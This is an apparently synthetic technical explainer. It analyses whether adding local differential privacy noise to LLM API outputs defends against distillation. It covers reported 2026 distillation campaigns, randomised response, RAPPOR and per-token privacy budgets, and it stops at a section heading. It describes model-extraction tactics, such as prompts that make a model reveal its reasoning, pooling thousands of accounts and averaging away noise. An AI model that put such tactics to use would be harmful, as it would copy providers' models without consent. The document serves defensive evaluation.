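# Local differential privacy on LLM outputs as a defence against distillation

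## Background: what an API gives away and what local differential privacy promises

Companies that sell access to a large language model usually keep the model on their own servers. Customers send questions and receive answers through an API (application programming interface), a channel by which one program makes requests of another. Anyone who collects enough of these answers can use them to train a second model to behave like the first, a practice known as distillation. The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model being trained is the student. A distiller is anyone who queries the API to train a student without the provider's consent.

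One proposed defence is for the provider to randomise its answers before release so that each one satisfies local differential privacy (LDP), a mathematical guarantee that researchers developed for collecting sensitive data from individuals. Google built LDP into RAPPOR, its 2014 system for gathering browser statistics. LDP appeals to providers because its guarantee is proven and holds whatever the recipient later does with the data. It is less clear that the guarantee covers what a provider wants to protect, and judging that requires knowing what an API releases.

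### What comes back from a query

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed list of them, its vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers, and a formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

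p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ_j exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature. Raising T makes the probabilities more even, while lowering it concentrates them on the likeliest tokens. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 draws.

Suppose the text so far is "She closed the" and only three next tokens are possible: "door", "book" and "window", with logits of 5, 4 and 2. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%. A customer who gets only text sees one word, most often "door". Some APIs also return token probabilities, typically for the few most likely tokens, which would show the customer all three probabilities at once. A text-only customer could estimate them by repeating the query. A thousand repeats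 would give the share of "door" with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

Providers have also begun to withhold some text. Many recent models write out their reasoning (the "chain of thought") before they answer, and this reasoning is valuable to anyone training a student. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Claude API returns a coded reference in place of the raw reasoning, and Claude now summarises that reasoning before it responds.

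### Training on the answers

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal description of the procedure. An attacker can send up to B queries to a target model M but cannot look inside it. The attacker chooses prompts x₁ to x_N, records the answers M(x₁) to M(x_N), and trains a model M′ to minimise the total discrepancy between its outputs and the recorded ones. The measure of discrepancy depends on what the API returned.

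With text alone, the student pays a penalty at each position t for having given a low probability s_t to the token y_t that the teacher drew:

text loss = −Σ_t log s_t(y_t)

With probabilities, the penalty covers every token v in the vocabulary, weighted by the teacher's own probability p_t(v):

probability loss = −Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) log s_t(v)

The second gives the student more information. A student that sees the full split learns in one step that "book" is a plausible alternative to "door", which it could not learn from a single sample of "door". But for any given preceding text, the text loss averaged over the teacher's random draws is exactly the probability loss. Sampled text is therefore already a noisy report of the teacher's probabilities. Students learn from it despite that noise, and a defence that adds noise only increases the amount already there.

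Neither kind of training recovers the teacher's parameters, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Zhao and colleagues treat parameter recovery as a separate attack and judge complete recovery impractical for models of that size, though attackers may recover some of the parameters. A distiller doesn't need them. The student can differ from the teacher in design and size and still compete for the same customers, as long as it writes code or plans a task about as well. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which students surpassed their teachers. Model extraction is the general name for copying a model's behaviour or its parameters through queries, and a provider that keeps every parameter secret can still have its model's behaviour copied.

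### The campaigns reported in 2026

Distillation is an ordinary engineering method. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) acknowledges that AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In it, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with more than 13 million by MiniMax, more than 3.4 million by Moonshot and more than 150,000 by DeepSeek. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which is not unusual for a busy customer. Anthropic says it detected the campaigns through repetition across accounts, with variations on one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times, all directed at the same narrow skill.

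The numbers in Anthropic's September report are much larger. It described campaigns by seven laboratories and gave counts for five. The counts cover different periods, so the table adds a daily average, assuming "between May and July" means all 92 days.

| Laboratory | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
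| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The other two were SenseTime, which allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which allegedly set up its own reseller to collect them. The Alibaba campaign shows how much a distiller can get from text alone. According to Anthropic, Alibaba included a fixed prompt in each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the final answer, then saved the results as training examples for its Qwen models. Distillers can use answers for more than imitation. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had also made Claude grade other answers against a rubric, so that the grades could steer a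 student model's training.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made similar charges in a joint cybersecurity advisory of September 2026. They accused six firms of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Five of the six also appear in Anthropic's September report; the sixth is StepFun. The agencies recommended, among other remedies, subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation at the end of September, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

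All of these accounts come from the accusers. Anthropic sells the model it says was distilled, uses the same documents to argue for export controls on its rivals' chips, and attributes traffic to particular firms largely from its own logs. Its count for Alibaba has also risen. In June it reported nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September figure is five times as large and covers an overlapping period, so either the traffic grew enormously over the summer or Anthropic later traced more of it to Alibaba.

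China's commerce ministry called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. When the US government accused Moonshot in July of building its Kimi K3 model on Anthropic's technology, Beijing replied that China's AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that outside researchers objected at the time, before the September reports, that the evidence was missing. Alibaba did not respond when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times asked it for comment in June. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), instead quoted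 Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a widely used compression technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back.

Even if every count is right, the number of exchanges does not measure how much a student gained from them. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can significantly improve coding, reasoning and the use of software tools with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. For judging a defence, the order of magnitude matters more than the disputed question of who did what, and the accounts agree that there were millions of exchanges. Future campaigns may collect fewer, since Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that harvested data fell by around 90 to 99%.

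In a representative example, a provider's model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and gives 500-token answers, and a distiller collects 16 million of them, or 8 billion tokens in all. The vocabulary size and answer length are assumed round numbers. The number of answers matches the February total and would take about ten days to collect at the average rate alleged against Alibaba. Since each of the 500 positions can hold any of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^500 = 10^2500 possible answers to every prompt, nearly all of them gibberish.

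### The guarantee

LDP applies to a randomised procedure A that takes a true value and puts out a noisy report of it. The procedure satisfies ε-LDP if, for every two possible true values v and v′ and every set S of possible reports,

Pr[A(v) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(v′) ∈ S]

Because v and v′ can be swapped, the two probabilities must lie within a factor of e^ε of each other in both directions. Someone who sees the report can therefore never be sure which value produced it. The number ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means more noise. At ε = 0 the report carries no information about the value. At ε = 1 the probabilities may differ by a factor of 2.7, and at ε = 10 they may differ by a factor of 22,000, which leaves very little protection.

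The standard illustration of local differential privacy is a survey on an embarrassing subject. It uses randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. An interviewer wants to know what share of a town has evaded taxes. In a common version of the method, each resident flips a coin out of the interviewer's sight and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the resident flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth.

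A tax evader then says "yes" with probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and an honest taxpayer does so with probability 0.25. The ratio is 3, and it is the same for "no" with the roles reversed, so the survey satisfies LDP with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. No answer can therefore shift the odds that a resident is an evader by more than a factor of three. If the interviewer initially thought there was a 20% chance that a resident was an evader (odds of 1 to 4), a "yes" raises the odds to 3 to 4, or a chance of about 43%, so the resident is still more likely to be honest.

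The town as a whole has no such cover. Write π for the true share of evaders and Y for the share of residents who say "yes". On average

Y = 0.75π + 0.25(1 − π) = 0.25 + 0.5π

and so the interviewer can estimate π as 2(Y − 0.25). If 3,500 of 10,000 residents say "yes", Y is 0.35 and the estimate is 20%. Correcting for noise of a known distribution in this way is called debiasing. Some error remains, because the coins do not fall exactly half and half, but it shrinks as the survey grows. With 10,000 residents the coins put the estimate off by about 0.87 percentage points (one standard deviation), and with a million by less than 0.09. Each resident's budget is ln 3 in both cases. The interviewer learns the town's share ten times more precisely, and nobody in it has given up any more privacy.

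In central differential privacy, the residents give their true answers to a trusted party, which adds noise once, to the total, and publishes only the noisy total. The guarantee is that changing one person's data changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. This method is much more accurate. At the same ε = ln 3, a standard way of adding noise puts the count of evaders off by about 1.3 people however large the town is, while the coins put it off by about 87 in a town of 10,000. Local privacy is less accurate because every report has to carry enough noise to hide its own contents, but it doesn't require the residents to trust anyone.

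In the proposed defence, the provider takes the resident's role, adding noise to each output before releasing it, and the distiller takes the interviewer's. Adding central noise to a published total would not help here, because customers buy individual answers. When several releases concern the same secret, their privacy budgets add up, so the guarantee for all of them together is weaker, with an ε equal to the sum of their individual ε's.

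The survey is meant to reveal the town's share of tax evaders while hiding each resident's answer. In distillation, the distiller takes the interviewer's place, and the provider wants it to fail. The distiller is after an ability, such as skill at debugging code, which is a regularity across many of the 16 million answers rather than something contained in any one of them. In that respect, the ability is more like the town's share than like any resident's secret. The comparison is not exact, because the interviewer asks everybody the same yes-or-no question, while the distiller's prompts differ and each has 10^2500 possible answers. The noise needed to hide a single answer could therefore be far more destructive than the noise from a pair of coins. The question is whether noise that hides each answer also hides the ability behind all of them.

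## Deciding what the noise should protect: one answer, one training record or the whole model

A differential privacy guarantee covers only the secret its designer chose, so noise can protect every answer without protecting the ability that produced them. The e^ε limit is meaningless until someone specifies which pairs of possible secrets it applies to. That choice sets the unit of protection, the thing whose change the guarantee hides. In the tax survey, the unit was one resident's answer. A language model provider could choose one answer to one prompt, one record in the training data, or the whole model. The provider could advertise a "differentially private API" with ε = 1 in all three cases, even though the guarantees would protect very different things.

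### One answer

The proposed defence, LDP on outputs, takes the single answer as its unit. Let a and a′ be any two answers that the model might give to a prompt, and let r be the text that the customer receives. For every a, a′ and r,

Pr[customer receives r, if the model's answer was a] ≤ e^ε · Pr[customer receives r, if it was a′]

Someone who reads r cannot be sure what the model would have answered to this prompt. This helps when the answer itself is sensitive. For example, an onlooker who sees a health service recommend insulin to a patient can infer something about the patient's weight. A provider worried about distillation does not need to hide individual answers, since it sells them to the people who read them. Under this guarantee, each of the distiller's 16 million answers has its own budget and fresh noise, like a separate resident's reply in the tax survey, and the guarantee does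 not limit what the distiller can learn from the pattern across them.

Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, prove a version of this for a classifier that answers yes or no. The server flips each label at random, with a probability that may vary from query to query but always stays below one half. A distiller who picks the model with the lowest expected error on the flipped labels then recovers the original classifier exactly, because the true label is still the more likely one at every query and any other function would disagree with the noisy labels more often. With the tax survey's coins (ε = ln 3), an honest customer would get a wrong label a quarter of the time, while the distiller would end up with a copy that always gives the original classifier's answer.

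The theorem assumes unlimited data and a student that can represent the teacher, and a 500-token answer has far more than two possible values. It therefore doesn't establish how much noise someone distilling a language model can overcome in practice. But it does show that a guarantee for each answer doesn't ensure that the teacher's function is protected.

An experiment in *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports this. It tested a different kind of per-query protection, in which a classifier gives the same label to every input within some distance of the one queried, so the label conceals that input's fine details. Against an attack that reconstructs faces resembling the training data, this protection cut the success rate from 73% to 21% while the classifier kept 98.4% of its accuracy. With randomised response on the labels, the attack still succeeded 71% of the time at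 95.4% accuracy.

The new protection lost its advantage against distillation. Jin and colleagues trained a student on the labels of a protected image classifier, and the student's accuracy fell only as the teacher's own accuracy fell. They attribute at least part of the protection to the teacher's loss of accuracy. They argue that a distillation attack does not depend on any single query, since "the signal lives in the aggregate", and suggest limiting queries as a better defence.

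### One training record

The second choice comes from the usual purpose of differential privacy in machine learning, which is to protect the people whose data went into a model. The secrets are now two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one record, such as one patient's notes. Practical versions add a small allowance δ, often around one in a million, for outputs that break the e^ε limit. For a randomised procedure A and any set S of outputs,

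Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Private training is one way to achieve this. The developer limits how far any one record can move the model's parameters at each training step and adds noise to the step. The guarantee then applies to the finished parameters, so the API can answer any number of queries without weakening it.

The alternative is private prediction, which randomises the model's outputs instead of its parameters. It seems to suit an API, since outsiders never see the parameters. However, every prediction draws on the training records again and uses up more of the privacy budget, and a model makes a new prediction for each token it generates.

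Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, give the cost per token. They wanted to produce artificial text that resembled a sensitive dataset. They placed each sensitive text in its own prompt, ran a batch of about 250 prompts in parallel and averaged the logits before drawing the next token. Before averaging, they squeezed every logit into the range from −10 to 10, so that no single text could shift the average far. Ordinary sampling supplied the randomness. For s prompts in a batch, a logit limit of c and a temperature of T, the cost of r tokens is

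ρ = (r/2) · (c/(sT))²

ε = ρ + √(4ρ · ln(1/δ))

They got good results with s = 250, c = 10, T = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶. At those settings, each token adds 0.0002 to ρ, and a 500-token answer has an ε of about 2.5. If the same 250 texts were used for all 8 billion tokens in the running example, ε would reach about 1.6 million, which is no protection.

Amin and colleagues generated more text within the same privacy budget in two ways. They used each sensitive text in only one batch, so the output of other batches did not count against that text's budget. They also drew a token from a prompt without sensitive text whenever that made little difference to the probabilities, and such tokens used none of the budget. They produced from 2,500 examples at ε = 1 to 200,000 at ε = 10.

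The system in *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) stops answering when its fixed privacy budget runs out. PMixED, an earlier method, instead blends models trained on private data with a public model, and gives the public model more weight as the number of tokens to be covered grows. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) reports that PMixED kept at most 56% of the improvement that private data could have brought, and between 1% and 3% at a million tokens. The distiller in the running example collects 8,000 times as many tokens.

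Protecting individual records does almost nothing to prevent distillation, because a model's skill at debugging code does not depend on any one record. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani trained 128 versions of a small language model, each on a different half of the private data, and added noise only where the versions disagreed about the next token. Their guarantee, which is related to differential privacy, limits how much an observer learns on average. When each version chose its most likely token, all 128 agreed at 83.4% of positions, and such agreement needs no noise. The data as a whole supports these shared predictions, and they are what a distiller wants. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani list model extraction as a separate threat.

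Privacy researchers use distillation as a tool. In PATE, a well-known method described by Amin and colleagues, a group of teacher models privately labels a limited set of images, and a student trained on those labels can then answer any number of queries. Text that hides individual records can also be good teaching material, and its designers intend it to be. When Amin and colleagues showed another language model 64 artificial examples generated privately at ε = 1, it sorted news articles with 78.7% accuracy, compared with 84.7% with 64 real examples and 24.8% with none.

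Private training is no better in this respect. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, explain why with a logistic regression, a simple model that computes the probability of a "yes" from d numerical features x:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), and therefore ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β

An attacker who sees p can calculate the left side of the second equation. Each query gives one linear equation in the d coefficients w and the constant β, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for all of them. A training procedure that ignores its data and sets w and β to zero is perfectly private, with ε = 0, because no record can influence the result. Every query to the resulting model returns p = 0.5, and the attacker can still use d + 1 suitable queries to find that w and β are zero.

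That thought experiment used a worthless model, but the algebra is the same for a useful one. Suppose private training on two features gives w = (0.8, −1.3) and β = 0.4. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) return probabilities of 0.599, 0.769 and 0.289. Taking their log-odds gives 0.4, 1.2 and −0.9, and subtracting the first value from the other two gives 0.8 and −1.3. The noise added during training affected which coefficients the provider ended up with, but the attacker still recovers those coefficients, which are what customers pay for.

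Tramèr and colleagues carried out the basic attack on Amazon's service, though they did not test privately trained models. In the cases they highlight, they copied logistic regressions with 650 to 1,485 queries, and the copies matched the originals on every tested input. Someone distilling a language model works from its answers rather than its parameters, and private training does not make those answers any less informative about the finished model.

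### The whole model

Tramèr and colleagues suggested that a better defence would apply differential privacy to the model's parameters, so that a query could not distinguish "closely neighboring model parameters". They left open how to do this and what privacy budget it would need. Hiding only the differences between close neighbours would be a weak defence against distillation, because a distiller who cannot tell the provider's model from its near neighbours has still found a model that is about as good. A guarantee that covers only a family of strong models has the same problem, since any of them would suit the distiller.

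To bar distillation, the guarantee has to cover pairs of models that differ in the ability the distiller wants, including a good model and a useless one. For any two models M and M′, any n prompts and any set S of transcripts,

Pr[transcript of M ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[transcript of M′ ∈ S]

A transcript here means all n answers. Each answer releases information about the same secret, so the privacy budgets of all 16 million answers add up, and ε has to cover the total.

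A small enough ε would stop distillation. *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (2016) discusses the equivalent guarantee for databases, "free-lunch privacy", under which every possible pair of databases must look alike. The information in the output can never exceed ε, whatever the recipient knew beforehand. If a model were protected at ε = 10, the distiller's 8 billion tokens could reveal at most about 14 bits about which model produced them, less than it takes to store two letters of plain text.

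Honest customers would fare no better. Suppose a customer sends n programming tasks and would be satisfied if 90% of the resulting programs worked. If a useless model, after the noise, meets this standard one time in a million, the good model can meet it at most 2.7 times in a million at ε = 1, and at most 2.2% of the time at ε = 10. These limits apply even if the customer isn't trying to identify the model, because the inequality holds for every set of transcripts, including the set that would satisfy the customer.

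*The Boundary Between Privacy and Utility in Data Anonymization* makes a similar argument about published databases, which are of any use only if a reader can tell whether every entry matches a query or none does. For an API, it follows that if n answers aren't enough to tell a good model from a useless one, an honest customer who sends n queries can't tell them apart either.

One way to satisfy the guarantee and still give good answers is to take them from a public model. The API would then return working programs whichever private model was behind it. But customers could get that quality elsewhere, and the guarantee would still limit what the provider's own model could add. PMixed protects records rather than whole models, but its outputs drift towards the public model's, which shows what such a service would be like.

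### Fewer queries and separate accounts

Customers and distillers send different numbers of queries. If a customer sends 100 and a distiller sends 16 million, perhaps the same noise could be light enough for the customer but too heavy for the distiller.

The budget makes this difficult. Suppose the provider sets ε = 10 for all 16 million answers and divides it evenly. A customer's 100 answers then have a combined budget of about 0.00006, which makes the good model and the useless one practically indistinguishable over those answers. If the provider instead gives every 100 answers a combined budget of 10, the distiller's total is 1.6 million by simple addition, and the guarantee rules out nothing. More careful accounting changes these figures, but the customer's share still cannot exceed the total.

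The reply is stronger if it concerns what distillers learn in practice. With a huge ε, the provider can no longer prove protection, but a student may still fail to learn. A customer can use one good answer, whereas a distiller needs a great many. Xian and colleagues plotted published results for BDPL, a defence that randomises a classifier's labels near the boundary between two classes. After 1,000 queries from the attacker, about 90% of the released labels were correct and the copy agreed with the original about 62% of the time. By 20,000 queries, both figures were close to 80%.

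There was therefore a range of query counts in which customers did well and the copy did badly. Xian and colleagues attribute the copy's poor start to a shortage of data, which the attacker overcame by sending more queries. A cap on queries would have kept the attacker in that range, but the noise did not. For simple models, the range may not exist. Tramèr and colleagues used 1,150 queries to copy one decision tree hosted by the company BigML, and they point out that any customer who wants more predictions than that has a financial reason to copy the model.

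A separate budget for each account looks more promising, but its guarantee covers only what one account sees, and it weakens when accounts pool their answers. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February used about 24,000 accounts. With a budget of 1 per account, the distiller would have had a total budget of about 24,000. A real customer with one account would have only ε = 1 for all their queries, and the good model could satisfy that customer at most 2.7 times as often as the useless one. The provider would need to verify that its accounts belong to different people. If it can do that, it can also cap each customer's queries without adding noise to the answers.

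### Questions for a reviewer

Claims of this kind are common enough that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has published advice on judging them. The lack of standards makes differential privacy harder to use well, according to NIST, which gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody could ever re-identify a person in a database. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, set out the institute's advice for organisations that have to assess such promises. For a "differentially private API" sold as a defence against distillation, a reviewer could ask:

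1. Which two things does the noise make hard to tell apart? The provider should be able to write down the pair. If it consists of two answers or two training sets, the guarantee does not cover the model's abilities.
2. If the pair consists of two models, may one of them be useless? If so, how do customers get good answers? If not, what does the guarantee prevent a distiller from learning?
3. How many tokens does the stated ε cover, and what happens after that? A budget that resets every month covers only a month of answers.
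4. Does the budget apply to an account, to a verified customer or to everyone together? What is the total if 24,000 accounts share their answers?
5. At the stated ε, how much better are the released answers than those of a public model?

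## Choosing a randomiser and computing the budget of one answer

How a provider should randomise single answers depends mostly on how many different answers the product can give. A content filter has two, a tool that sorts support tickets may have a dozen, and the chatbot in the running example has 10^2500. The ε needed to keep answers accurate grows with the number of possible answers, and for free text it is in the thousands.

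### Yes-or-no answers

In the tax survey, two coins made each resident tell the truth 75% of the time. A provider can choose the probability directly. If it gives the true answer with probability t and the opposite one otherwise, the two possible secrets produce the same report with probabilities t and 1 − t. The ratio between them is e^ε, so

t = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

With binary randomised response, customers get the right answer 73% of the time at ε = 1 and 88% of the time at ε = 2, and they need ε = 4.6 to get it 99% of the time. The method would suit an API that decides whether a comment breaks a forum's rules or whether a piece of code passes a review.

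Kairouz, Bonawitz and Ramage (2016), in *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy*, prove that with two possible answers, randomised response is the best randomiser at every ε for estimating the share of "yes" answers, so there is little point in looking for a better one. Any other two-valued procedure with the same guarantee is equivalent to randomised response with more noise added. In the proposed defence, this favours the distiller, who is the one making the estimate.

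The formula covers one report. A distiller who repeats a question and gets fresh noise each time can quickly average the noise away. In *RAPPOR*, Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014) consider one person who answers the two-coin survey 100 times and says "yes" 75 times. Each "yes" multiplies the odds that the truth is "yes" by three, and each "no" divides them by three, so together the 100 answers multiply the odds by 3^50. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the truth was "no" is 1.39 × 10^−24.

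Their remedy is memoisation, storing the noisy answer and reusing it. Every later report then repeats the first, so the budget stays at ln 3 however often someone asks. Erlingsson and colleagues note that memoisation is fully effective only if the true value stays fixed or changes in an uncorrelated way. Their extreme counterexample is a person who reports their age in days every day. Each day's true value is new and gets its own noise, but all the values depend on one date of birth, so the reports together reveal that date.

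RAPPOR uses memoisation, storing one noisy version of each true value on each user's device. A provider with a yes-or-no product cannot copy this directly, because "yes" and "no" would each always turn into the same reply, leaving the filter always right, always wrong or stuck on one reply. The provider would have to store answers by prompt instead, and share the store across accounts. *RAPPOR* warns that people with several accounts or devices can receive several independent noisy versions of the same value, which partly defeats memoisation. Separate stores for the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report would have allowed 24,000 independent draws for every prompt.

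Storing one answer per prompt stops a distiller from averaging repeats of one question, but it also stops honest customers from getting a new answer by asking again when the first looks wrong. It does not meet the condition on correlated values, because one model produces the answers to all the distiller's prompts, much as one date of birth determines all of a person's ages.

### RAPPOR's two layers

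Google built RAPPOR for reports with many possible values, such as the address of a browser's home page. The browser does the following:

1. **Signal.** It starts with a row of k bits, all 0. It puts the true value through h hash functions, each of which picks a position in the row, and sets those bits to 1. Such a row is a Bloom filter. Two different values may share some bits.
2. **Permanent randomised response.** For each bit, it keeps the true setting with probability 1 − f. Otherwise it writes a 1 or a 0 with equal probability. It stores the resulting noisy row and uses it for every future report on that value.
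3. **Instantaneous randomised response.** For each report, it makes a fresh row from the stored one. A bit in the fresh row is 1 with probability q if the stored bit is 1, and with probability p if the stored bit is 0.
4. **Report.** It sends the fresh row to the server.

Erlingsson and colleagues illustrate this by encoding the value "68" in a row of 256 bits with four hash functions, using f = 0.5, p = 0.5 and q = 0.75. The true row had four bits set to 1. The stored row had 69, including only two of the original four, and the report had 145.

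Someone who collects enough reports can work out the stored row exactly, but learns no more than that. The lifetime budget is therefore the budget of the stored row:

ε∞ = 2h ln((1 − f/2) / (f/2))

A bit whose true value is 1 is stored as 1 with probability 1 − f/2, and a bit whose true value is 0 is stored as 1 with probability f/2. The ratio of these probabilities is the most that one bit can shift the odds between two values. Each value sets up to h bits, so two values can differ in up to 2h bits, and ε∞ is 2h times the natural log of the ratio. With f = 0.5 and two hash functions (h = 2), the ratio is 3 and up to four bits differ, so ε∞ = 4 ln 3, or about 4.4.

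A single report has been through both layers of noise and costs less. The probabilities of seeing a 1 in it are

q* = (f/2)(p + q) + (1 − f)q, if the true bit was 1

p* = (f/2)(p + q) + (1 − f)p, if the true bit was 0

and its budget is

ε₁ = h ln( q*(1 − p*) / (p*(1 − q*)) )

The fraction here already covers two differing bits, one from each value, so the formula needs no separate factor of 2. Setting q = 1 and p = 0 removes the second layer and turns this formula into the one for ε∞. With f = 0.5, p = 0.5, q = 0.75 and two hash functions, q* is 0.6875, p* is 0.5625 and ε₁ is 1.07. For home pages in Chrome, Google used f = 0.75, for which *RAPPOR* reports ε₁ = 0.53. The lifetime budget at that setting works out to about 2.0. As one browser sends more reports, its total privacy loss rises from 0.53 towards 2.0.

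The second layer's main purpose is to stop anyone from using the stored row to track a browser. An API provider does not need to hide which company sent an answer, so it could drop that layer. It could also drop the Bloom filter and give each possible value its own bit. Any two values then differ in exactly two bits, so each bit gets half the budget and is correct with probability e^(ε/2) / (1 + e^(ε/2)).

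For one token from a vocabulary of 100,000, RAPPOR at ε = 1 marks each token correctly as present or absent 62% of the time. The report would therefore mark about 37,800 wrong tokens as present and omit the right one 38% of the time. At ε = 13.7, it would nearly always include the right token, along with about 106 wrong ones. An analyst with enough reports can estimate how common each value is, although rare values require very large samples. A customer who wants the next word of a sentence can't use such a list. RAPPOR therefore suits a product that publishes usage statistics rather than one that sells answers, although *AlignDP* (2025) proposes it for the more common events in a language model's output.

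### Multiple choice and single tokens

k-ary randomised response returns a readable answer. It gives the true one of k possible answers with probability

t = e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

and each of the others with probability 1 / (e^ε + k − 1). To find the budget for a chosen level of accuracy, the provider can turn this round:

ε = ln( t(k − 1) / (1 − t) )

With two possible answers, k-ary randomised response is the same as binary randomised response. An API that sorts customer emails into four departments could use the four-answer version, and 90% accuracy would require ε = 3.3. *BlockRR* (2026) reviews variants for numbers, so a service that grades essays could also randomise its scores.

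Free text requires choosing among the whole vocabulary at every position. The last column of the table shows the budget for a 500-token answer, which is 500 times the budget for one token.

| ε per token | True answer, 2 choices | True answer, 4 choices | True token, 100,000 choices | ε for 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 48% | 0.0027% | 500 |
| 2 | 88% | 71% | 0.0074% | 1,000 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 98% | 0.15% | 2,500 |
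| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 18% | 5,000 |
| 11.5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50% | 5,750 |
| 13.7 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 90% | 6,850 |
| 16.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% | 8,050 |

At ε = 1, which would be a respectable budget for a survey, the true token appears with a probability of about 2.7 × 10^−5, or once in 37,000 positions. Keeping it 90% of the time requires ε ≈ 13.7, and a 500-token answer would still contain about 50 random tokens. Kairouz and colleagues point out that setting ε = ln k, about 11.5 here, preserves the true value half the time, which they consider a reasonable form of deniability. However, that setting also allows one output token to shift the odds between two candidate true tokens by a factor of up to 100,000.

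The provider could randomise the whole answer as a single choice among 10^2500 possible answers. Returning the true answer half the time would then require ε = 5,756. At ε = 10, the provider would return the true answer less than once in 10^2495 attempts, and gibberish the rest of the time.

A more sophisticated randomiser won't help, at least when nothing is known about the answer beforehand. *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues, 2021) gives the procedure with the highest possible chance of returning the truth at a given ε, for any set of prior probabilities. When all the values are equally likely, that procedure is k-ary randomised response. RAPPOR can be better for estimating frequencies when ε is small, but a provider would have no reason to prefer it, because better estimates help the distiller and customers would get an unreadable list. For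 ε above ln(k/2), which is 10.8 with this vocabulary, Kairouz and colleagues show that k-ary response is at least as accurate as RAPPOR by one standard measure of error.

The formula also appears in work on private text generation. Majmudar, Dupuy and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Decoding in Large Language Models*, wanted to stop a model from revealing its training data. They mixed its next-token probabilities with a uniform distribution, giving the model a weight of λ, and drew tokens from the mixture. This is the same as drawing a token from the model, keeping it with probability λ and otherwise replacing it with a random token from the whole vocabulary. The cost per token is

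ε = ln( (1 + (k − 1)λ) / (1 − λ) )

which is again 13.7 for λ = 0.9 and k = 100,000.

They tested it on a model with about 2 billion parameters and a vocabulary of around 150,000, by hiding 15% of the tokens in 125,000 training examples and having the model fill them in. They judged the model unusable at λ ≤ 0.2, where ε was at most 50 per example, and saw little damage at the top of their range, around ε = 80. They took this as a sign of "reasonable privacy guarantees at a minimal cost in utility". That reading is generous, because an ε of 80 allows the odds to shift by a factor of 10^34, and the formula implies that these totals cover only about five tokens per example.

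By their figures, with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each output token uses 10.5 of the budget at λ = 0.2 and 14.1 at λ = 0.9. Most of this comes from the size of the vocabulary, so the budget used is large even at λ = 0.2, when four-fifths of the output is random. *DP-Fusion* (2025) tested the method on 100 court documents and measured its protection with attacks. As λ rose from 0.1 to 0.9, one attack's success rate rose from 16% to 66%. The text also became more fluent, with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text looks to a language model, falling from 14.2 to 4.0.

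### Why a shortlist breaks the guarantee

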